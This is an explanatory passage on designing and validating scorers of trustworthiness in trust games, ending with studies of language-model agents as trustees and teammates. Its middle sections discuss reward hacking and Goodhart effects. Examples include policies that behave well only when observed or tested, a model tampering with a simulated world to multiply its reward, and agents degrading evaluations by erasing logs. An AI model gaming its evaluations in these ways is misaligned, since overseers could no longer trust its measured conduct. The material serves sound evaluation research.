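A trustee could also announce how it behaves. *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2009) compared such announcements with evidence of past conduct. An investor could keep 2 points or invest them, and the trustee could then split the resulting 8 points equally or keep them all. After five ordinary rounds, players played ten more. In some sessions, the trustee began each of these rounds by sending a message saying what it would do. In others, the investor saw the trustee's most recent choice, and some sessions had both. Partners changed every round.

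| Rounds 6 to 15 | Investors who invest | Trustees who split |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 41% |
| Message only | 41% | 40% |
| Last choice visible | 63% | 82% |
| Both | 71% | 88% |

Messages made no significant difference. When investors could see one of a trustee's past choices, trustees split twice as often, until the last one or two rounds, when the rate fell to about the level of the sessions without observation. The investor in the final round still learned what the trustee had done, but no later investor would. Trustees met a different investor each time, so at the end they mainly lost the chance to make a good impression on the next one.

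Self-reports after the fact are also unreliable. In *Fooling Myself or Fooling Observers?*, Andreoni and Sanchez found that trust-game players who had made selfish choices misstated their beliefs about how kind their opponent was. A later task designed to bring out their true beliefs produced significantly more accurate answers. A scorer should give a policy no credit for describing itself as fair unless something else in the record supports the description.

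### Three possible scores

**Disclosure at a price.** The examiner lets the trustee pay a fee of, say, 1 unit to show the amount it received, and records how often it pays. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean the trustee has something to hide. In Kamei's study, a fee of only 5 percent of a player's endowment kept almost a third of the most generous players from disclosing.

A better score is the disclosure rate after fair returns minus the rate after poor ones. A trustee that always discloses or never discloses scores zero, while one that discloses only its good rounds scores close to 1. In Kamei's version with free disclosure and random partners, the disclosure rate was 0.945 for the group of largest contributors and 0.128 for the group of smallest, a difference of about 0.82. A trustee that always makes fair returns has no poor ones to compare, so the examiner has to force one, for instance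 by allowing it to send back only 10 out of 60 in one round. If it discloses in every round except that one, it is disclosing selectively to make its record look better.

This score depends on who sees the evidence, because openness can invite exploitation, as it did among Kamei's random partners. Kirchsteiger and colleagues found that when a player's record showed cooperation even after a partner defected, first movers were more likely to enter but less likely to cooperate. A player who stops disclosing to such partners may only be protecting itself. A fair trustee is safer because it moves last and the investor cannot take anything from it. In other games, a scorer should test whether the policy discloses to a later examiner who has nothing to gain.

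The score should also protect privacy by not requiring players to identify themselves. A person may reasonably refuse to tell strangers who they are, and an examiner needs to know only what they did. Kamei's disclosure experiment used no identity numbers, and players revealed what they had done without revealing who they were.

**Change in conduct when unobserved.** The examiner runs the same policy with the amount visible to the investor and with it hidden, and subtracts the returned shares:

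score = share returned when visible − share returned when hidden

Each share is the total returned divided by the total received, over equal numbers of 20s and 60s. The concealer's share is 0.5 when the investor can see and 0.25 (20 out of 80) when the investor cannot, so its score is the difference, 0.25. The fair returner scores 0.

The trustee does not have to disclose anything to be scored, so the score does not penalise it for valuing privacy or avoiding exploitation. The same comparison, with checks switched on and off, would detect the policy Perret and colleagues modelled, which cooperates until its partner stops checking. To measure whether the trustee uses noise as cover, the examiner can compare what it chooses to send when payments always arrive with what it chooses to send when one in five goes missing. However, the examiner always sees the amounts, and a trustee that knows this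 may behave well because it is being watched.

**Information in the record.** The examiner counts the rounds in which someone who knows the rules, but not the policy, could work out the returned share from the record alone. In the hidden-amount game, a return of 30 must have come from 60, so the share is one half. A return of 10 could be half of 20 or a sixth of 60. A return of 0 is a share of zero whatever the amount was.

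The table adds one more trustee, a level payer. It returns half when the amount is visible. When the amount is hidden, it returns 20 whether it received 20 or 60.

| Trustee | Returns from 20 and from 60 when hidden | Change when unobserved | Rounds in which the record fixes the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair returner that shows the amount | 10, 30 | 0 | All |
| Fair returner with no way to show it | 10, 30 | 0 | Half |
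| Fair returner that erases its log | 10, 30 | 0 | None |
| Level payer | 20, 20 | 0 | None |
| Concealer | 10, 10 | 0.25 | None |
| Taker | 0, 0 | 0 | All |

The level payer's returns reveal nothing about the multiplier, but the concealment is innocent. The policy keeps 20 on average, the same as the fair returner, and spares the investor the risk. Its record alone looks as bad as the concealer's, and only the change in conduct distinguishes the two. A fair returner with no way to show the amount loses marks because of a rule of the game, so the examiner should compare each policy's record with the most informative one it could have left.

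A finer version of the score measures information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. If the trustee is equally likely to be a fair returner or a concealer, one return removes an average of 0.31 bits of uncertainty when the amount is hidden from the investor and 0.5 bits when it is visible. Some uncertainty remains even when the amount is visible, because both kinds of trustee behave identically when they receive 20. The score depends on which policies the examiner considers possible and how likely each one is, so the examiner should specify both before looking at the record.

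## Combining the measures and validating the scorer

A single ranking of trustees requires combining some of the measures described so far. The combination can be flawed even when each measure is sensible, so the combined scorer needs its own checks.

### A scorer that passes five cases

A plausible first attempt gives equal weight to joint payoff and to sharing, both taken from one game with the trigger investor:

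score = ½ × (joint payoff / 300) + ½ × (mean returned share, capped at ½) / ½

Because of the cap, a trustee earns no extra credit for returning more than half.

| Trustee | Payoff part | Sharing part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair returner | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Full returner | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Last-round defector | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Minimal returner | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Taker | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

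The ordering rule specifies the order of eight pairs among these five trustees, and the scorer orders all eight correctly. But it also gives 1.0 to the selective exploiter and the concealer, which play exactly like the fair returner in this game. Among all seven trustees, the rule specifies the order of 14 pairs. The scorer orders ten of them correctly and gives equal scores to the two trustees in each of the other four.

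The last-round defector's gap also shrinks in longer games, as it did for the mean returned share alone. In *n* rounds it is 0.5/*n*.

High returns in early rounds can even fully offset keeping everything in the last one. Suppose a trustee returns 17 of the 30 available in each of the first nine rounds and keeps all 30 in the tenth. Its mean returned share is 0.51, which the cap reduces to 0.5, so it scores 1.0. Capping each round's share before averaging would lower the score to 0.95.

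The payoff part causes a different problem, because it gives half the marks to any trustee that keeps the investor sending. The most profitable policy against the trigger investor, returning 10 for nine rounds and then nothing, scores 0.8 and leaves the investor with 90 units. The taker leaves the investor with the same amount but scores 0.2.

### Sums, minimums and thresholds

A better scorer uses situations in which the flawed trustees behave differently. Suppose the examiner runs three tests with an investor who always sends 10. The score for each test rises in proportion to the share the trustee returns, from 0 for returning nothing to 1 for returning half or more.

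- **Last round.** The trustee knows the length of the game, and the examiner looks only at round ten.
- **Lost payment.** The return in round three disappears, and the examiner looks at rounds four to nine.
- **Hidden amount.** Over eight rounds before the last, the trustee receives 20 four times and 60 four times, and the investor can't see which.

| Trustee | Last round | Lost payment | Hidden amount | Average | Minimum |
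|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair returner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full returner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Concealer | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Last-round defector | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Selective exploiter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Minimal returner | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Taker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Weighted sums.** Any weighted sum that gives every test a positive weight, including the average, gets all 14 pairs right. Most of the improvement over the first scorer therefore comes from better tests. A sum still lets good results on some tests offset a bad result on another. The last-round defector scores above the minimal returner because its good conduct in two tests outweighs complete theft in the third.

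A minimum rule, which scores a trustee by its worst test, removes that compensation. But it gives the last-round defector and the selective exploiter the same score as the taker, so it gets only 12 of the 14 pairs right. It also gives the concealer the same score as the minimal returner, although the concealer returns more when the amount is visible and the two are otherwise identical.

Multiplying the results has the same drawback. In a blog post about governing AI agents, Thomson proposes a score that multiplies several components of trustworthiness, so that a strong result on one can't make up for a very low result on another. He tested it only on his own scenarios. Multiplying the results of the three tests here would give the last-round defector, the selective exploiter and the taker the same score of zero.

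A rule called leximin breaks the ties by comparing two trustees' worst results, then their second-worst if those are equal, and so on. The last-round defector's results, from worst to best, are 0, 1 and 1, which beat the taker's 0, 0 and 0. Leximin ranks all 14 pairs correctly and also puts the concealer above the minimal returner.

The examiner can instead apply a series of thresholds in order and grade each trustee by how many it passes before its first failure.

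1. Does the investor get back at least what it sent in ordinary play?
2. Does the investor gain in ordinary play?
3. Does it still gain in the last round?
4. Does it still gain after a lost payment?
5. Does it still gain when it can't see the amount?

The taker passes none of the five questions, the minimal returner one, the last-round defector two, the selective exploiter three and the concealer four. The fair and full returners pass all five. This order agrees with all 14 pairs, but the ranking of the flawed trustees depends on the order of the questions. If the question about hidden amounts came before the one about the last round, the concealer would drop below the last-round defector. A trustee that always returned 11 would also pass all five, so an examiner who uses thresholds still needs a measure of how much the investor gains.

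Leximin is the best of these rules for the running example because good conduct in one situation never offsets theft in another, and the rule still distinguishes a partial failure from a complete one. The examiner should publish the separate test results next to the ranking, because the last-round defector and the selective exploiter tie under both the average and leximin, but an investor would need different precautions against each.

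Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, calls this loss of information "feedback aliasing". He had language models write programs for groups of agents, then revise them using feedback on their performance. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, a group can earn little either because too few agents clean or because too many do, and the average reward doesn't show which. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, total reward per time step rose from 1.79 to 2.75 when the model was also given measures of equality, sustainability and peace. However, each condition had only three independent runs, and the results overlapped. In Gathering, a game without this ambiguity, the extra measures made almost no difference.

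Evidence preservation also belongs in a separate column, because adding it to the total would raise the taker's score for openness, and a reader could mistake the higher score for generosity.

### Checking the order against known cases

Psychologists often check a questionnaire by giving it to groups that should score differently, which they call known-groups validity. For example, patients with an anxiety disorder should score higher on an anxiety test than people without one. The seven trustees provide the same kind of check for the scorer, using policies instead of groups of people.

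Closely matched pairs are more informative than groups, because a difference between two groups can have many causes. Gardner and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to language software in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts made small changes to existing test questions that usually changed the right answer. A program that relied on a superficial clue would give the old answer to the new question. Each pair of trustees should come with a written note of how the two differ, such as "the same in every situation except round ten".

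The basic result is the share of pairs that the scorer orders correctly, with a tie counting as a failure. It is easy to read too much into this figure, because the pairs overlap. Fourteen independent coin tosses would all come up heads about once in 16,000 attempts. But a random ranking of the seven trustees gets all 14 pairs right whenever the fair and full returners take the top two places and the taker comes last:

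(2 × 24) / 5,040 ≈ 1 percent

For the five trustees in the first table, the figure is 3 percent. Adding policies is therefore more useful than adding comparisons among the same few.

Results should include both the share of pairs ordered correctly and the false-pass rate, the proportion of failures that a judge wrongly accepts. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses this rate to measure how much an automated judge has come to reward form over outcome. With a pass mark of 0.9, the first scorer accepts three of the five flawed trustees, a false-pass rate of 60 percent, even though it orders 71 percent of the pairs correctly.

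**Margins against noise.** A correct order also has to survive chance variation. Suppose random, normally distributed errors change each round's returned share with a standard deviation of 0.1. Leaving the cap aside, the difference between two trustees' scores after one ten-round game each has a standard error of

0.1 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.045

The true gap between the fair returner and the last-round defector is only 0.05, so the first scorer would put them in the wrong order about 13 percent of the time. In a 100-round game, that would rise to 36 percent because the gap shrinks faster than the noise. In the last round alone, the gap is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.14, so even a single game would give the wrong order only about twice in 10,000 comparisons.

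A minimum is more sensitive to noise than an average. If each of three test results has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest will average about 0.08 below a fair returner's true result. With ten tests, the shortfall is about 0.15. An examiner who uses a minimum or leximin should therefore give every trustee the same number of tests.

**Held-out pairs.** A designer who sees the scorer fail on a pair usually adds a test for that failure, so the pair no longer provides independent evidence. Someone else should write more pairs and keep them secret until the scorer is final. That person should know the three requirements for the target but not the formula, because a designer tends to think of the same situations when writing tests and inventing cheats.

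**Convergence and discrimination.** *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring several traits, each by several methods. A measure should agree with other methods of measuring the same trait (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different traits, even those that use the same method (discriminant validity).

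For trustees, the traits could be generosity and openness, and the methods could be reading the code and running tests. If the generosity score from the code disagrees with the one from the tests, at least one is wrong. If the generosity and openness scores always rise together, the scorer may be measuring the same trait twice. To find out, the examiner needs trustees with every combination of the traits, including one that openly keeps the money and one that returns a fair share but erases its log.

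Correlations can be misleading without that variety. Across the five trustees in the first table, joint payoff and the capped returned share have a correlation of 0.95, but this depends entirely on the taker. The other four trustees all have a joint payoff of 300, so the correlation is undefined without the taker.

### Changes that should not matter

A scorer should rank trustees in the same order after changes unrelated to their conduct. To check this, the examiner can rename the variables in a trustee's program, run the tests in a different order, or add several copies of one trustee to the set. Adding copies would expose any score that depends on the other trustees in the population, as EigenJesus and EigenMoses do.

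Some changes preserve the order of the scores but distort the distances between them. If the experimenter paid every player a fixed fee of 100 units, the highest possible joint payoff would rise from 300 to 500, and the joint payoff in the taker's game would rise from 120 to 320. With its formula adjusted for the new maximum, the first scorer would give the taker 0.32 instead of 0.2 for the same theft.

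The designer should also vary the weights. The first scorer ranks the five trustees in the same order however it weights payoff and sharing, as long as both have some weight, and it always falsely ties the fair returner, the selective exploiter and the concealer. Stability under different weights therefore can't show that a scorer is right, since every version may omit the same thing.

Varying the weights shows which parts of a ranking depend on the choice of weights. With equal weights on the three tests, the last-round defector scores 0.67 and the minimal returner 0.61. With weights of 0.4 for the last-round test and 0.3 for each of the others, they score 0.60 and 0.62, which reverses their order. The examiner should report that their order depends on the weights.

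### Searching for the highest score

Every check so far uses policies that somebody thought of. The designer should also search for the policy that scores highest, or that earns the most while still scoring well, and examine what it does. This tests for Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

A trustee designed to earn as much as possible while getting a perfect result on all three tests would return half only in round ten, after a payment has gone missing, or when the amount is hidden, and keep everything otherwise. With an investor who always sends, it would make 285 units in an ordinary game and leave the investor with 15. It would still score 1.0 under leximin, the minimum and the average, the same as the fair returner, because none of the three tests covers the first nine rounds of an ordinary game.

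The repair is to add ordinary play as a fourth test. A new search would then find something else, such as a trustee that starts to steal after a second lost payment. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this cycle has a structural cause. They adapt an economic model in which an employee neglects the parts of a job that the employer doesn't measure. Let λ be the extent to which the evaluation drives behaviour, *w* the true importance of some quality and *r* the weight the evaluation puts on it. The agent then acts as if the quality's importance were

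λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation measures it

(1 − λ)*w* if it doesn't

For example, suppose a programmer has ten hours to improve a trustee's conduct in ordinary play and after lost payments. The examiner measures only conduct in ordinary play. Both situations matter equally (*w* = *r* = 1), λ is one half, and quality in each situation grows with the square root of the time spent on it. The ideal division is five hours each, but the programmer acts as if the weights were 1 and ½, so spends eight hours on ordinary play and two on lost payments.

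The conclusion follows fairly directly from the assumption that the evaluation always influences behaviour and always leaves something out. The prediction of where neglect will appear is more useful. Wang and Huang also conjecture, with only a partial formal analysis, that sufficiently capable agents go from gaming an evaluation to degrading it. For example, a trustee might erase its log.

Reading the winning policy shows what to fix. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes exploits of the scoring rule from exploits of the environment, such as software bugs, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. A designer would fix a bad scoring rule by changing what earns points, and a bug by changing the test program.

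Researchers still need to read the code, even when they use separate measures. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to attack his framework, it found five ways to tamper with the simulated world. The attacks raised reward as much as 59-fold and also improved the social measures. He found no such attacks in his ordinary runs.

### When a score is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a search can't go wrong. In their setting, a policy receives a reward at each step, and its value is the expected total. The designer cares about one reward function, the true reward, but the search maximises another, the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

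true value of A < true value of B, and

proxy value of A > proxy value of B

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy value can never lower the true value. A tie in either value doesn't count as a reversal.

Two trustees are enough to show a hackable pair. Suppose the designer wants the investor to gain in as many rounds as possible but rewards the trustee for each unit it returns. Over ten rounds, trustee A returns 17 units in each of the first nine and nothing in the last, while trustee B returns 14 in every round. A has the higher proxy value, 153 against 140, but B has the higher true value because its investor gains in ten rounds instead of nine.

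Whether a proxy is safe depends on which policies the search can reach. Skalse and colleagues' first theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the search can slightly raise or lower the probability of every action in every situation. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

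Suppose the true reward is the total number of units a trustee returns to an investor who always sends 10, and the proxy counts only those returned in round ten.

| Trustee | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Fair returner | 150 | 15 |
| Last-round defector | 135 | 0 |
| Taker | 0 | 0 |
| Returns half with probability 1/10 in each round | 15 | 1.5 |

The proxy never reverses the order of the first three trustees, although it ties the last-round defector with the taker. The fourth trustee is possible only if trustees can also choose at random. The proxy ranks it above the last-round defector, even though it returns only a ninth as much to the investor. In general, unless the proxy and the true value always rise and fall together, some small change to the policy will raise the proxy and lower the true value.

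It doesn't help to consider only policies that are close to the best or that rarely act at random, because each of these sets contains an open set. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. A trust game played in whole units meets these assumptions if the "situation" includes everything that has happened so far. The theorem doesn't directly cover the minimum or leximin, because a minimum over tests isn't a total of rewards. But the selfish programmer's trustee shows that they can fail in the same way.

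The second theorem is more encouraging. It states that any finite list of policies has a proxy that never reverses the true order, is not trivial and does not simply copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs one more condition. If we describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, the resulting points must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, they always do. If one policy has a higher true reward, a proxy can only rank the two the same way, reverse them or tie them, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively.

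The difference between the theorems limits what a test on seven trustees can show. A scorer can rank this finite list correctly and still fail once a programmer can adjust the policy, so a correct ranking is weak evidence that the score is safe to maximise.

Leaving details out of a scorer makes it simpler but is not always safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it for only one is not, because it would then earn more for cleaning that room than for cleaning both of the others. In this example, leaving things out is safe only if, taken together, they matter no more than any one thing the score includes. The first scorer fails that condition because it counts the 15 units that an investor loses to a last-round defector but leaves out the selective exploiter's behaviour after a lost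 payment, which can cost a forgiving investor 105.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even two policies in opposite order, however small the difference and even if no search would ever find those policies. A hackable proxy therefore won't necessarily cause problems, although only an unhackable one is guaranteed to be safe to maximise.

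### How hard the search pushes

Later work has looked for weaker guarantees that a practical scorer might meet. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour, and require a proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations and actions that occur under that policy. The proxy is hackable if maximising it yields less true reward than the base policy does.

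Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in all five environments they tested. In a traffic simulator, average speed correlated with shorter journeys as long as the self-driving cars behaved like human drivers. When the cars learned to maximise average speed, they blocked the motorway entrances, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. The true reward, based on total journey time, fell from −2,280 to −57,380. Adding a penalty for straying from the base policy raised it to −1,150. However, they report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer usually can't measure.

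They also proved a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let *r* be the correlation under the base policy, and let *D* measure how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's (the chi-squared divergence). With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)*D*))

With *r* = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 when *D* = 1. When *D* = 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward may have gone down. The bound doesn't apply if the new policy does something that never happens under the base policy. Ordinary trustees never keep everything after a forgiven loss, so a scorer that works well on them has no guarantee of working on a trustee that does.

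*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and proves that its corrected proxies are not hackable in this sense. This guarantee only rules out doing worse than the reference policy, which may be poor.

Searching through more candidate policies also raises the chance of selecting one that exploits a flaw in the scorer. Suppose one policy in a thousand does this and outscores every honest policy. If a designer picks the highest-scoring of ten random candidates, the chance of picking an exploit is about 1 percent. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100 percent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the general result that selection stays useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure, but can become useless or harmful if extreme errors are more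 common.

Moderate selection can therefore help when extreme selection would do damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an imperfect proxy can improve on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), under fairly general conditions the true reward changes direction at most once as selection on the proxy strengthens. If these conditions hold, an examiner can strengthen the search in steps, check a sample of winners by hand at each step, and stop when the winners' conduct starts to worsen.

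The tests can also poorly represent the investors a trustee will meet. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers the case where the reward is correct but the simulated world differs from the real one. Its results are similar to the first theorem of Skalse and colleagues. With enough freedom to adjust the policy, some pair of policies will rank one way in the simulation and the other way in reality, unless all policies rank the same in both worlds or have equal value in one of them.

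It also limits how large such reversals can be. If each round's reward is between 0 and 1, the effective length of the game is *h* rounds, and the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most δ, then the two worlds can't disagree about a pair by more than the following amount in both directions:

*h* − *h* / (1 + (*h* − 1)δ)

Suppose *h* = 10 and one payment in a hundred goes missing in reality but never in the tests. Then δ = 0.01 and the limit is 0.83. If instead the tests use the trigger investor but real investors always forgive, the tests and reality differ completely after a poor return, so δ = 1. The limit is then 9 out of a possible 10, which guarantees very little.

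### What a perfect result leaves open

Suppose a scorer orders every pair correctly, including the held-out ones, and the search finds no exploit. Its verdict on a new trustee still depends on the few situations that the tests produce. Even in a simplified game where the investor sends 10 or nothing and the trustee returns half or nothing, a round can go three ways. Over ten rounds the trustee could face

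1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3⁹ = 29,524

different situations in which it has to decide. Twelve test games cover at most 120 of them, or 0.4 percent. A computer could check all 29,524 if the trustee's rule involves no chance. With any whole number of units, though, there are more than 10²¹ situations, so the examiner would have to read the code or prove something about it.

A perfect result doesn't establish the trustee's motive either, for the same reasons that led to scoring conduct instead of motive. It also doesn't show that the agreed order was right. If the judges, the designer and whoever wrote the held-out pairs all forgot that a trustee might enrich its investor at an outsider's expense, the scorer could pass every test and still reward that conduct.

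## Scoring language-model agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue text it is given. To make one play the trust game, an experimenter writes the rules and the earlier rounds into a prompt and asks how much to send or return. Nobody can read a rule such as "keep everything in round ten" off the billions of numbers inside the program, so the experimenter has to run tests, some of which would be impossible with a person.

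A model has access to earlier games only if the experimenter includes them in the prompt. The experimenter can therefore present the same four rounds a hundred times and count how often the model makes each return in round five. The experimenter can also invent the history. To look for a selective exploiter, the experimenter need only describe a lost payment in round three and an investor who sent again in round four, then ask for the model's return.

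A person who plays one round as trustee shows how much they would return for only one investment amount. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) asks 20 models, including the GPT-5 family and Grok-4.1-Fast, how much they would return for each whole-number investment from 0 to 8, which covers every possible investment in that game.

### The wording of the task

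A small change in the prompt can change the strategy being measured. In the trust game in *Social Priors* (2026), models read a record of ten exchanges in which their partner had reciprocated, then chose how much to send. The versions labelled antisocial sent $7.3 to a generic person but only $3.7 to someone described as a user of an AI assistant. The versions labelled prosocial sent about $8.6 to both. When a random device decided the returns and the displayed amounts stayed the same, both groups sent almost equal sums ($9.0 and $8.9). Their attitudes to risk were therefore similar, and the gap came from how they treated the person.

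The trust game probably also appears in a model's training text, so the model may give the answer it has read instead of the one it would give in an unfamiliar situation. Some prompts make this more likely, such as one in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) that opens by calling the task a standard trust-game experiment. The prompts in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) use the letters J and F for cooperation and defection, which hides the usual names but leaves the payoffs recognisable. An examiner can go further by keeping the structure of the game and changing the story, the multiplier and the amounts. If changing the story alone changes the returned share a lot, the familiar version was a poor guide to how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations.

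The opposite risk is that a model misreads the rules and looks kind or selfish by accident, like the trustee who thought returned money triples. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes how Fontana and colleagues guarded against this by checking that Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 understood the prisoner's dilemma before scoring their play.

### Three chatbots in the trust game

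Xie and colleagues (2024) reported that language models send money in trust games when playing the role of invented people with names and addresses. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, also tested models without any persona and extended the work to repeated games. They typed their prompts into the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024, so their results describe models that are now almost three years old.

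Both players started with 12 points. The investor could send the trustee 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which were tripled. The trustee could then return any part of its total, including its original 12. Some games lasted one round and others six. In a third version, a die roll could end the game early. The human figures came from an earlier experiment with 82 women.

In the one-round game, the chatbots and the people all sent about half of their points, but they differed in how much they gave back. The table shows the share of its total that the trustee returned.

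| | One-round game | First round of six |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 17% | 34% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 32% | 51% |
| Bard | about 27% | 17% |
| Claude | 23% | 21% |

These figures are shares of a total that includes the trustee's own 12 points, so returning the same number of points gives a lower share here than in the running example. If the investor sends 8 points, the trustee holds 36, and the investor breaks even when the trustee returns 8 of them, or 22 percent. The investor would get back about 6 points at the human average and about 11.5 at ChatGPT-4's.

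Instructing chatbots to be selfish or unselfish greatly changed how much they returned. In the one-round game, a "selfish" Claude returned nothing and a "selfish" ChatGPT-4 returned 7 percent, while the three "unselfish" chatbots returned between 37 and 50 percent. Ou and colleagues sorted the human participants by how much they had given away in a separate task. The least generous group returned 18 percent and the most generous returned 20 percent, a much smaller gap than between the selfish and unselfish chatbots. Changing a chatbot's persona also affected the results two to two and a half times as much as changing the chatbot, so a model's score depends largely on its prompt.

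The chatbots barely reacted to how much their partners returned. When a trustee's returned share rose by 10 percentage points, human investors sent about 14 percentage points more of their endowment in the next round. ChatGPT-4 sent 0.3 points more and Claude sent 2.3 points less. Behaviour also shifted between similar games. The "selfish" Claude sent 20 percent of its endowment in the one-round game, 66 percent in the first round of the six-round game and 18 percent when a die could end the game early.

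Ou and colleagues conclude that the occasional signs of adaptation were random and not a stable trait. However, each chatbot played both roles, so it never had to work out how an independent partner was behaving. This may partly explain the weak reactions. A trigger investor run by separate code would have given a cleaner test.

These results do not hold for later models. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) also found three early models more cooperative overall than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found that two models from the same company differed sharply. GPT-4o cooperated too readily and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini, a model built to reason before answering, played closer to the strategy that would maximise its own payoff.

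### Paid checking against a memoryless copy

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by whether a model stops paying to check its teammates' work. Four agents must give a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle and can see which teammates have endorsed answers to the others, but not the answers themselves. In each round an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random, so continuing to check is also dangerous.

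Three of the agents, A, B and C, run on the model being tested. The fourth, D, follows a script that lets Chen choose whether its answers are right or wrong. The team plays a series of games, and the agents carry a summary from each game to the next.

Some models check often by default, so a raw count of checks would not separate general caution from distrust. Chen therefore compares each model with a memoryless copy, which reasons normally within a game but retains nothing from earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

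| Model | Memoryless copy | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable D, the first four models checked roughly 60 to 85 percent less than their memoryless copies. These reductions are unlikely to be due to chance, although each model played only five series with a reliable D and ten with each pattern of failures. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is doubtful because Chen describes its reduction as significant in the main text but not in the appendix.

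Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost six times a game and earned the least in every condition. Frequent checking did not protect its agents in this game, because when D was sometimes wrong, 99 percent of their deaths came from nobody volunteering.

### Trust or thrift?

A model that had only learned to save coins would also check less. Chen's main reply is that such a model would check less everywhere, whereas these models respond to D's record. Multiplying the number of checks by the share aimed at D's puzzle roughly tests this reply.

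| Checks of D's puzzle per game | Memoryless copy | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.18 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0 | 0.76 |

When D was reliable, the models made fewer checks across the whole team. Opus made 3.53 fewer checks per game, but only about 1.0 of these were checks on D. The rest were on teammates also running on Opus. GPT-5.1 made 2.38 fewer checks, of which about 0.14 were on D. The models may have come to trust the whole team, which would be reasonable if their copies were also good at arithmetic. Thrift or a learned routine would produce the same pattern. Chen also quotes an Opus agent that describes everyone escaping in a single round, which leaves little time for checking.

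The agents' response to a teammate's mistake is better evidence. After teammate D made a single early mistake, GPT-5.1 checked D's puzzle about nine times as often as it did when D was always right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from never checking it to checking it in most games. A coin was worth the same in both conditions, so thrift can't explain the difference. Opus became more careful with D and with its other teammates.

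Sonnet, by contrast, behaved almost the same whether or not D had made the early mistake. But when D failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at D, compared with 24 percent when the two failures were spread out. So the evidence for trust is good for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mixed for Opus, and weak for Sonnet if we look only at the fall from 5.30 to 2.20.

A more direct test would replace D with a stranger after several games in which D was reliable, and tell the other agents about the change. If they had learned to trust D, they should check the newcomer about as often as the memoryless copies do. If they had learned to be thrifty or to follow a routine, they should still check very little.

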